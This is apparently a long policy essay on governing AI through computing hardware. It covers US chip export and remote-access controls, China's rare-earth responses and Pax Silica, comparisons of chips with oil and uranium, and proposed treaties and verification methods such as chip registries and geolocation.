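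An American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers computing power for companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 each. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work among them.

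Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes American-owned data centres. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the bureau as demanding "robust due diligence", including on a customer's indirect owners. Much of the rule's effect will depend on whether data centres can identify who is behind shell companies, which already defeat many checks on physical shipments.

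### China's countermeasures

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures.

China's most effective countermeasure so far has been to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in products such as strong magnets. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of the metals, and some car factories abroad had to stop production. In October it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export products in which controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little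 as 0.1 percent of the value. The measure worked much like the American rules on foreign-made chips.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025. China then suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China had used a chokepoint of its own to get American export controls relaxed, which the Soviet Union never did with CoCom's controls.

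China has extended its pause on rare earth export curbs by two months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). The pause now runs only to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne (2026, *China extends US trade truce by 2 months*). Ng (2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) reports that Trump and Xi's summit on 19 November left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

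China is also trying to replace foreign chips, and keeping out the H200 leaves more of the market to domestic producers such as Huawei. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

China also restricts exports of its own AI technology, though it condemns the American licensing system for AI. In August 2020 it added speech synthesis and personalised recommendation to the list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave it a say over any sale of ByteDance's video app TikTok. In October 2026 it moved to extend its licensing system by drafting controls on 23 AI technologies.

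### Have the chip controls worked?

A rough calculation suggests that the controls have reduced China's computing power. Before 2022, Chinese customers provided about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. ChinaTalk cites a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, so China would have about 4 million if it held the same share of computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that it has 2.8 million, including rented chips, and that only about 1.8 million of these are in the country. The comparison is crude because American companies' spending has grown so fast that China's share might have fallen even without the controls.

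Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can also sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters built from them.

Critics can answer that smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of ChinaTalk's total, so the controls have changed the way Chinese companies get computing power at least as much as the amount they get. Controls also encourage Chinese customers to buy from Huawei, whose sales then fund better chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" and says the H200 policy makes enforcement harder. It also warns of trade-offs between security, innovation and the competitiveness of American companies.

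The case for controlling chipmaking machines is stronger than the case for controlling chips. Huawei's low output suggests that China cannot yet replace the foreign equipment and memory it lacks. Machines are also harder to smuggle, since a chip fits in a suitcase but a lithography machine is as large as a bus and needs its maker's engineers to install it. But the controls on machines depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments, which can change their minds.

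### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of the minerals, energy, chips and equipment that AI needs. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Israel signed its declaration with the United States. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the American think tank ITIF.

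The signatories of the Pax Silica declaration promise to cooperate on supply chains and encourage investment in one another's industries. The declaration does not set up a common list of goods to withhold from China, give members a vote on one another's sales or provide for inspections. When the European Union signed in June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentioned stronger supply chains, better coordination and new business, but not export controls.

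Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* describes a Pax Silica scheme to speed AI-related cargo from member countries through Panama. This makes Pax Silica closer in purpose to the International Energy Agency, which protects its members against shortages, than to CoCom. But the agency requires its members to hold oil stocks, and Pax Silica has no comparable requirement.

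### A regime, a club or one state's policy

| | CoCom | Wassenaar | AI-chip controls | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Informal agreement | Political commitment | National laws | Declaration |
| **Common control list** | Yes | Yes | No, but overlapping lists for machines | No |
| **Who can stop a sale** | Any member | The exporter's government | The United States, where its rules reach, and the exporter's government | The exporter's government |
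| **Russia and China** | Targets | Russia inside, China outside | Targets | Outside |

In Krasner's terms, the governments that restrict chips and chipmaking machines share the principle that China's access to advanced computing is a security risk, and they may also share a norm of restraint. They have no common rules for chips and no procedure for making decisions together. The controls on chipmaking machines come closest to a supplier club, because three governments negotiated them and each gave up sales. The United States alone sets the controls on chips, and other countries follow them because their factories depend on American technology.

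Washington can therefore change the chip controls without anyone else's approval. It announced, abandoned and replaced a worldwide licensing system in less than two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although the Commerce Department administers it. Days earlier, the Treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. ABC News reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

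America's allies in CoCom could veto American exceptions, but the Dutch and Japanese governments had no vote on letting Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Their companies are still giving up sales of chipmaking machines there. If Mastanduno is right that allies follow American restraint more readily than American demands, each licence for Nvidia makes it harder for Washington to ask for stricter limits on ASML.

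## How computing hardware compares with oil, uranium and traded goods

Governments that limited navies counted ships, and OPEC's members count barrels. A government that wanted to limit computing power could count chips, the memory inside them, the machines that make them or the data centres that house them. The dominant companies differ at each stage of the supply chain and are often in different countries.

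### From design to data centre

By late 2025 the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half the chips and over 66 percent of the AI computing power in use. Google came second, mostly with chips for its own data centres, and its share may be growing. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

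Nvidia and Google design chips and send the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. TSMC prints the finest circuits with ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which can weigh 165 tons. It then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and built in stacks.

| Stage | Who dominates it |
|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States), followed by Google |
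| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the most advanced type |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (United States) |

Memory was perhaps the tightest bottleneck in late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor output. A quota on high-bandwidth memory would therefore affect almost only AI, while a quota on advanced fabrication would also affect phones and laptops.

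China is building a separate supply chain because American controls have restricted Huawei's access to TSMC. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. Huawei has also depended on foreign parts. Engineers who took apart its leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

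Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so the expected totals in H100-equivalents are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

### Who has the computing power

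Epoch AI estimated from customs records in October 2026 that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Older estimates, based on lists of known supercomputers, put China's share at 15 percent. Such lists are incomplete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds because little information about the country's data centres is public.

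Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. These two and xAI, which owned most of its chips, together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world total in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Much of the rest runs search engines, chooses advertisements or serves other cloud customers.

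### The case for oil

The political scientists Russell and McGravey (2025) argue in *Digital oil* that oil is a better guide to AI and chips than nuclear technology, the more common comparison. Oil's history includes examples of governments working with private companies and managing a resource that the whole economy needs. Russell and McGravey recommend international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips. China's hold on rare earths partly supports this proposal, but the recent shortages have been in memory and other manufactured parts, which such bodies would not cover.

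The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, argues that computing power, like oil, is scarce, concentrated, controllable, and valuable to economies and armies. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* cites Germany's and Japan's oil shortages in the Second World War and notes that advanced chip production is even more concentrated than oil production. Japan's case is also a warning about cutting off supply, because after the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japan went to war and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

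The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another American think tank, accepts much of the comparison. However, CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues that computing power can't be controlled at a single point, the way oil can be controlled where it is extracted. Computing power depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres, which makes a traditional embargo harder and leaves only limited and conditional forms of pressure.

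A comparison with oil probably understates how much damage one chokepoint in chipmaking can do. Oil producers supply the market independently, so if an exporter with a tenth of the market stops selling, the world loses at most a tenth of its oil. The stages of chipmaking follow one another, so the slowest stage limits the output of the whole chain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month fabrication plants can make processors for 100 chips, packaging plants can package 80, and three equally large memory makers can together supply memory for 70. The industry then produces 70 chips a month. If one memory maker stops, output falls to about 47, and the fabrication and packaging plants stand partly idle. If the only maker of lithography machines stops, output hardly changes at first because the installed machines keep running, but the industry cannot expand.

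A government that controls one essential stage of chip production can deny chips to a buyer, but governments at every stage must cooperate to keep a promise of supply. A supplier club therefore suits computing hardware better than a regime for guaranteed access.

### Why there may be no OPEC for computing power

In *Datacenter Delusions*, the policy analyst Leicht asks whether a country could become an "AI oil state" by building data centres and renting them out. A major oil power of the 2010s controlled about 5 percent of world production. Leicht estimated in 2025 that the United Arab Emirates might reach 5 to 10 percent of the world's computing power if all its plans succeeded. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's more ambitious projects would together reach perhaps 2 percent.

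Besides the problem of size, exporters of computing power have no equivalent of OPEC in which to coordinate. They also have to keep buying new chips, mostly from American companies. A country that withheld its computing power to raise prices could therefore lose its own chip supply, a risk Saudi Arabia doesn't face when it shuts its wells.

Leicht also points out that nobody can stockpile what a data centre produces. Oil importers can replace lost deliveries from their tanks, as members of the International Energy Agency did in 2026, but a hospital that relies on a foreign data centre loses the service as soon as the connection fails. Withholding computing is therefore more powerful than withholding oil was. Countries can't rely on stockpiles, the main remedy that oil consumers adopted, but they could keep spare data centres instead.

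As war with Iran approached, CSIS warned that attackers could strike data centres in the Gulf as they had struck oil plants. Computing hardware has become more like oil in this respect, because cheap energy is drawing data centres to the oil states.

### The case for uranium

A 2024 report by Girish Sastry and eighteen co-authors makes the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues' summary of the report, argues that hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, such as data and algorithms, for four reasons.

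- **Detectable.** Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.
- **Excludable.** Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from particular users. It can hardly do that with an algorithm that someone has published.
- **Quantifiable.** Engineers can measure how many operations a chip performs each second and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.
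- **Concentrated.** Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

Enriched uranium has similar properties, which is why proposals for AI often borrow from nuclear safeguards. With both uranium and chips, a government can try to control a scarce physical input instead of the knowledge of how to use it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that controlling chips was among the main ideas they borrowed.

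Hatz also lists the objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Private companies lead AI development. Software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

Chips also lack the physical evidence that nuclear material provides. An inspector with a sample can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium and work out when plutonium was separated, as inspectors did in North Korea in 1992. A chip used to plan a military campaign is identical to one used to recommend films, so an inspector would need the operator's records or a device that had recorded the chip's work to learn how it had been used.

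Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. In one of the reviewed studies, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. This lesson does not depend on chips resembling uranium, and it implies that the unequal distribution of computing power is a greater obstacle to agreement than the technical differences.

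Heim and colleagues warn of dangers in their own approach. Close monitoring of data centres could expose private information, and whoever controlled the supply of computing power could abuse that control. They also mention that several people who wrote the original report worked at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the rules.

### Feature by feature

| Feature | Oil | Uranium and nuclear weapons | Traded goods | Computing hardware |
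|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Holders** | About a dozen large exporters | Nine states with weapons | Nearly every country | Two countries with about 80 percent |
| **Counting** | Members dispute output and capacity | Good at declared sites | Good at customs posts | Good at the factory, worse afterwards |
| **Concentration of supply** | Moderate | High for enrichment | Low for most goods | Very high at several stages |
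| **Substitutes** | More with time | Only plutonium | Usually many | Few for the chips, but better software reduces the need |
| **Durability** | Keeps underground, burns once | Thousands of years or more | Varies | About four years in leading use |
| **Ownership** | Companies, later mostly states | Mostly states | Mostly companies | Mostly companies |
| **Civilian and military use** | Same fuel | Enrichment differs | Mostly civilian | Same chips |
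| **Sellers and rivals** | Mostly different states | Largely the same states | Everyone buys and sells | Partly the same states |

Because the United States and China hold so much computing power, a cap on holdings might at first need only those two countries to agree, just as the missile limits of 1972 needed only the United States and the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States by then, while China has about a seventh of America's computing power. That gap makes a cap hard to negotiate, because a freeze would preserve it and equal limits at the American level would let China expand sevenfold.

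Concentrated supply gives a club of governments an unusually strong position. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could together block most advanced chipmaking elsewhere. The copper exporters of the 1970s lacked this power because competitors could replace the supply they withheld. In the cartel formula, the supply response of outside chipmakers is small for now, but it will grow if China learns to make better memory and lithography machines. China also has reason to want secure supplies. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption in the semiconductor trade.

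#### Counting chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones. Chip companies know how many they make and sell, but they mostly do not publish exact figures, so outsiders such as Epoch AI estimate the numbers from revenue. A regime could require the companies to report their sales to an inspectorate. The naval powers also had to report new battleships to one another, but they needed no inspectorate because rivals could see the ships from the shore.

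Governments would still have to agree on a unit for measuring computing hardware. Suppose one country has 1 million Nvidia B300 chips and another has 2 million Huawei Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI gives the specifications for both chips.

| | Operations per second (4-bit, quadrillions) | Memory traffic per second (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| One B300 | 13.5 | 8 |
| One Ascend 950DT | 2 | 4 |
| **One million B300s** | **13.5 million** | **8 million** |
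| **Two million Ascend 950DTs** | **4 million** | **8 million** |

The first country has more than three times as much computing power when measured in operations, but the two are equal in memory traffic, which often matters more when a model is producing text. Each government would argue for the unit that made its own holdings look smaller. Software makes the comparison harder, because Nvidia's is more mature and gets more useful work out of the hardware.

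The choice of measure also affects how quickly a limit becomes obsolete. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI. The naval powers faced a simpler version of this problem in 1922 and solved it by defining standard displacement, which remained usable for as long as their treaties lasted. Negotiators on chips would need a body that could revise the definition every year or two.

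Counting is good enough to support export licences and production reports. It is less suited to capping what each country holds, because the holdings are harder to find and the right unit of measurement keeps changing.

#### Training across several sites

A training run is easiest to detect when all its chips are in one place. A chip draws around 1,000 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, so a run on 100,000 chips needs about 200 megawatts. A site of that size needs large power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. If the developer divides the chips among 20 sites, each needs only 10 megawatts and looks much like an ordinary data centre.

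Spreading chips across several cities slows training, because the chips constantly exchange results and links between cities are slower than links inside a building. Developers can partly avoid this delay by letting each site work alone for many steps before it shares its results. Google trained its largest early Gemini model across several data centres. A secret network of small sites would be harder to run, because Google's sites had excellent connections and Google had no reason to hide them.

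The developer would still need 100,000 chips. Inspectors who looked only for large buildings could overlook them, but inspectors who tracked chips from the factory would notice that they were unaccounted for. The American rule of November 2026 addresses the legal version of this problem by counting linked data centres as one. An international agreement would need a similar definition.

#### Rented access

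Cloud computing lets companies use chips in other countries. A Chinese company can rent American-designed chips in Malaysia, and a count by country will attribute their computing power to Malaysia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts by owner instead and assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI appears to have much less computing power than it uses.

Renting out computing power also gives the seller more control than selling oil did. After 1973 Arab producers could not stop companies from rerouting oil to the countries under embargo. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, and the customer keeps no chips. Heim and colleagues note that the operator of a data centre can see how many chips a customer uses, when it uses them and how much internet traffic passes through them, without reading the customer's data. The traffic pattern gives some indication of what the chips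 are used for, because a cluster that serves the public needs constant traffic, while one that trains a model usually works on data stored nearby.

Controls on rented chips are weakest at identifying the customer, because shell companies can rent chips as well as buy them. Rental therefore favours a regime of common rules requiring cloud companies to identify large customers and refuse the same ones. If only American companies had to do so, customers could move to foreign competitors.

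#### Chips that age quickly

Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so a government that stops making it still has its bombs. Chips lose their value much sooner. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it.

A country's existing chips lose importance even faster from growth in the world's total than from wear. New computing capacity has been doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total grows at the same pace, a country that has 10 percent of the world's computing power and can neither buy nor make more chips would have 4 percent after a year and 1.6 percent after two. China makes its own chips, so its share would fall more slowly. Even so, a supplier club for chips could achieve within two years what would have taken a uranium club decades.

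Chips age quickly, which makes a reserve of them expensive to hold. Heim and colleagues mention a government reserve of computing power, which officials could use to speed up or slow down AI development. A reserve of 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, roughly the price of a B300, would cost $4 billion. Over a useful life of 3.9 years, it would lose about $1 billion of value a year, before electricity costs. Tin doesn't become obsolete as chips do, yet unsold stocks of it eventually bankrupted the International Tin Council. Short lifetimes therefore favour controlling new supplies over holding buffer stocks.

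#### Companies, soldiers and competitors

Private companies own most of the world's AI chips, and some data centres have several owners or serve as collateral for loans. Governments would have to bind these companies through national law, as they already do with export licences. International ownership, as proposed for atomic energy in 1946, would mean taking over the most valuable assets of some of the world's largest companies. In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government already owned the plants that made them. The companies could also make rules among themselves, as the oil companies did at Achnacarry, but an agreement to limit output could break antitrust law.

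Like private ownership, the mixture of civilian and military use favours coordinated licensing, but it does so by making caps on computing power hard to design. CSIS points out that a country could import chips for civilian purposes and turn them over to its army. An agreement that capped only military computing power would therefore be almost impossible to check, while one that capped all computing power would also restrict hospitals and advertisers. Chips fall among the technologies that Vaynman and Volpe consider hardest to limit, because their civilian and military uses look alike and nearly every industry needs them. Rules on particular uses may be easier to accept, but they would be harder for inspectors to verify.

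In the oil trade, exporters and importers were mostly different countries, and each side built its own organisation. The nuclear suppliers of 1975 included both superpowers, rivals that shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Computing hardware fits neither pattern. The United States is the leading designer of chips, their largest user and China's main rival. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are essential to the chip supply chain but do not compete to build the most advanced AI models, so when they restrict exports, they give up sales for an advantage that goes mainly to American companies. This division of roles favours a suppliers' club against China, but gives its members different reasons to stay in it.

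A trade regime would treat chips more like the whisky and machinery that governments bargained over at Geneva. Its central rule, most-favoured-nation treatment, would require sellers to offer China the same terms as everyone else, which is the opposite of what export controls do. The Geneva method of bargaining would apply to chips better than this rule. China needs American chips, the United States needs rare earths, most of which China refines, and in 2025 the two governments suspended restrictions on each other's supplies. This mutual dependence supports limited, reciprocal deals, but it also gives each government a reason to build its own supply.

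### How fast the same performance gets cheaper

The largest difference between computing hardware and the earlier resources is how quickly the amount needed for a task can fall. A barrel of crude oil contains about 6 gigajoules of energy, as it did in 1928, and cars and power stations took decades to become more efficient. The amount of computing that an AI task needs can fall by more than half in six months.

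In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) calculated for Epoch AI the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by an average of 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this to the price of a $50,000 car falling to $296 in two years.

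At that rate, somebody with a hundredth of today's budget can reach today's performance after t years, where

13^t = 100, so t = log 100 / log 13 ≈ 1.8 years.

The result depends on the rate, and estimates of it vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier estimates ranging from 3.23-fold on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, to as much as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

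| Fall in cost per year | Years until a hundredth of the budget is enough |
|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 0.7 |
| 13-fold | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 5-fold | 2.9 |
| 3.23-fold | 3.9 |

Individual cases vary widely around the average rate. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on a set of advanced science questions at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents per question. The cost fell about 725-fold, whereas the average rate would have produced a fall of less than 50-fold.

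TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) makes clear that all of these figures measure the cost of running a finished model, not the cost of training one or the price of chips alone. Computation per dollar of hardware has roughly doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. At that pace a hundredfold improvement would take about 17 years, so most of the recent fall in running costs must have come from other sources, such as better algorithms, smaller models and price competition.

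Training costs have also fallen, but the evidence is thinner. IAPS reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 from early 2023 for roughly a tenth of the training cost, because of better algorithms and chips. If that pace were typical, a hundredfold fall would take about three and a half years, but one pair of models is not enough to establish a rate. A country can also run a capable model without training it if someone else has released a copy.

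The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around 25 kilograms of uranium-235, because physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs. If the amount needed for a bomb fell 13-fold a year, it would be under 2 kilograms after one year and about 150 grams after two, and inspectors could no longer hope to find it. A fixed limit on hardware for running AI faces something close to this problem.

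The main reply is that those with more hardware benefit from the same improvements. IAPS argues that when algorithms improve, companies also train larger models and serve more users, and demand for chips has kept rising. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, adds that the leading models are themselves getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Suppose one country has 100 units of computing power and another has 1. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, the second can do what the first could do at the start, but the first can still do 100 times as much as the second.

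IAPS makes a similar argument against the view that scarcity helps China by forcing its companies to innovate. It points out that if having fewer chips were an advantage, countries would tax chip imports and companies would sell the chips they had.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on the regime's aim. Heim and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute capabilities. Two governments that care about which of them is ahead can keep limiting hardware, because the ratio of their holdings will still matter, much as the ratio of battleships did. A regime meant to stop anyone from gaining a particular ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, would only delay its spread, perhaps by eight months to four years at the rates above. The delay could still be worth having if governments used it to prepare defences.

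Limits on hardware may not even delay some models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A threshold low enough to cover a dangerous model trained with that little computing would also cover many harmless ones.

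## Proposed agreements on computing hardware and the first talks

Most proposals for an international agreement on computing hardware borrow from nuclear treaties, but some use other models, such as carbon markets. In 2026 the leaders of the United States and China agreed to resume official talks on the risks of AI, though they have not agreed to limit hardware.

### An agency and a treaty for chips

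In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) proposes a plan that begins with national law. Companies would notify their government before a very large training run, open their biggest data centres to auditors and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would monitor these national rules and help countries share the benefits of AI.

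A "Secure Chips Agreement" would give governments a reason to accept the agency. Only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import advanced chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accept safeguards. Members would first give each leading chip an identity number and list it in a registry. They would then track changes of ownership, carry out random audits and eventually build checks into the chips.

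Belfield points out that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies each. Under a chip treaty, there would therefore be fewer suppliers to supervise.

Access to chips would attract countries that have no other source, but it may not be enough for China. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips that Washington allows them to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of the project's five phases. China might object, as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch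 Plan, that its rivals would secure their lead before offering it terms.

### A pause button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want governments to be able to stop all training runs above a set size. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Their plan combines limits built into chips, a global registry, and controls on production and exports.

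They cite two thresholds that often appear in proposals: 10²⁵ operations for a whole training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the limit for a training run in

10²⁵ / 10²⁰ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Real clusters run below their top speed, but monthly inspections would still come too late. A pause would therefore need chips that stop automatically, or rules that prevent anyone from assembling such clusters without permission.

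Better algorithms would make any fixed threshold obsolete. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, using broad tests of ability. If a new model needed half as much computing to match an older one, for example, the panel could halve the threshold.

They say they do not assume governments already want a pause. Rivals would join only if they feared losing control of AI more than falling behind.

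### Tradable permits

In a carbon market, such as the one the European Union opened in 2005, governments cap total emissions and companies need a permit for every tonne they emit. Companies can buy permits from one another. A treaty could treat new chips the same way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a treaty allows 20 million H100-equivalents of new chips a year and gives two countries 10 million permits each. The leading country wants 16 million chips, while the other can obtain only 4 million. The leader buys its rival's 6 million unused permits at $2,000 each, so it pays $12 billion a year and the world total stays within the limit.

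Unlike a simple freeze, payments like these could compensate a country for staying behind. But rivals care a great deal about who owns the chips, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. The weaker country might refuse to sell at any price. Governments would also argue over the first allocation, as OPEC's members argue over baselines. European governments avoided some of that conflict by handing out too many free permits at first, and by 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero.

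### Trade threats

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal would keep it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to win a deal that binds both sides.

An example with invented payoffs shows when such a threat could work. Suppose China expects 3 from a deal and 4 from continuing to race, and the trade cuts would cost it 2. If p is the chance that Washington carries out the threat, racing is worth 4 − 2p. China prefers the deal when

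3 ≥ 4 − 2p, or p ≥ 0.5.

China's control of rare earths lowers p, because Washington knows that trade cuts would bring retaliation, as its tariffs did in 2025. A better offer would reduce the need for threats. If the deal were worth 3.5 to China, p would have to be only 0.25.

| Proposal | What members would declare or give up | Main checks | What would bring rivals in | Closest earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
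| Belfield's agency and chip treaty | Large training runs and data centres | Audits and a chip registry | Access to chips | IAEA and Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Pause button | Training above a threshold | Limits in chips, registry, audits | Fear of losing control of AI | Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties |
| Tradable permits | New chips above the cap | Registry and permit accounts | Income from selling permits | Carbon markets |
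| Trade threats | Fast development on both sides | Would have to come from another design | Fear of lost trade | Sugar convention's penal duties |

### Checking an agreement

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on hardware by how ready they are for use. Some appear at more than one level of readiness because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

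| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, power monitoring, customs data, physical inspection, export controls |
| Needs engineering work | Chip registry, identity checks on cloud customers, software that locates chips |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counters in chips, proof of how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve |

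#### Counting and locating chips

A registry would follow each chip from the factory until its owner destroys it. Inspectors could then examine a random sample. Suppose a country has 1 million registered chips and uses 1 percent of them for a banned training run. If inspectors can tell whether a chip took part, a sample of n chips includes at least one of the guilty ones with a probability of

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

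If the run uses 1 percent of the chips, a sample of 300 gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of detecting it. If it uses only 0.1 percent, they need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling cannot find chips that never entered the registry, so smuggled chips and unreported factories would be a bigger problem than the number of inspectors.

Inspectors would also need evidence of what each chip had done. Under one proposal, chips would save occasional snapshots of the model during training, so that inspectors could rerun short stretches of the training and see whether they get the same result. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both secure and efficient.

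To locate a chip, a server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal must travel both ways, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method depends on keeping the chip's secret key inside the chip, because a computer near the server could otherwise use the key to answer in its place.

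#### Inspecting data centres

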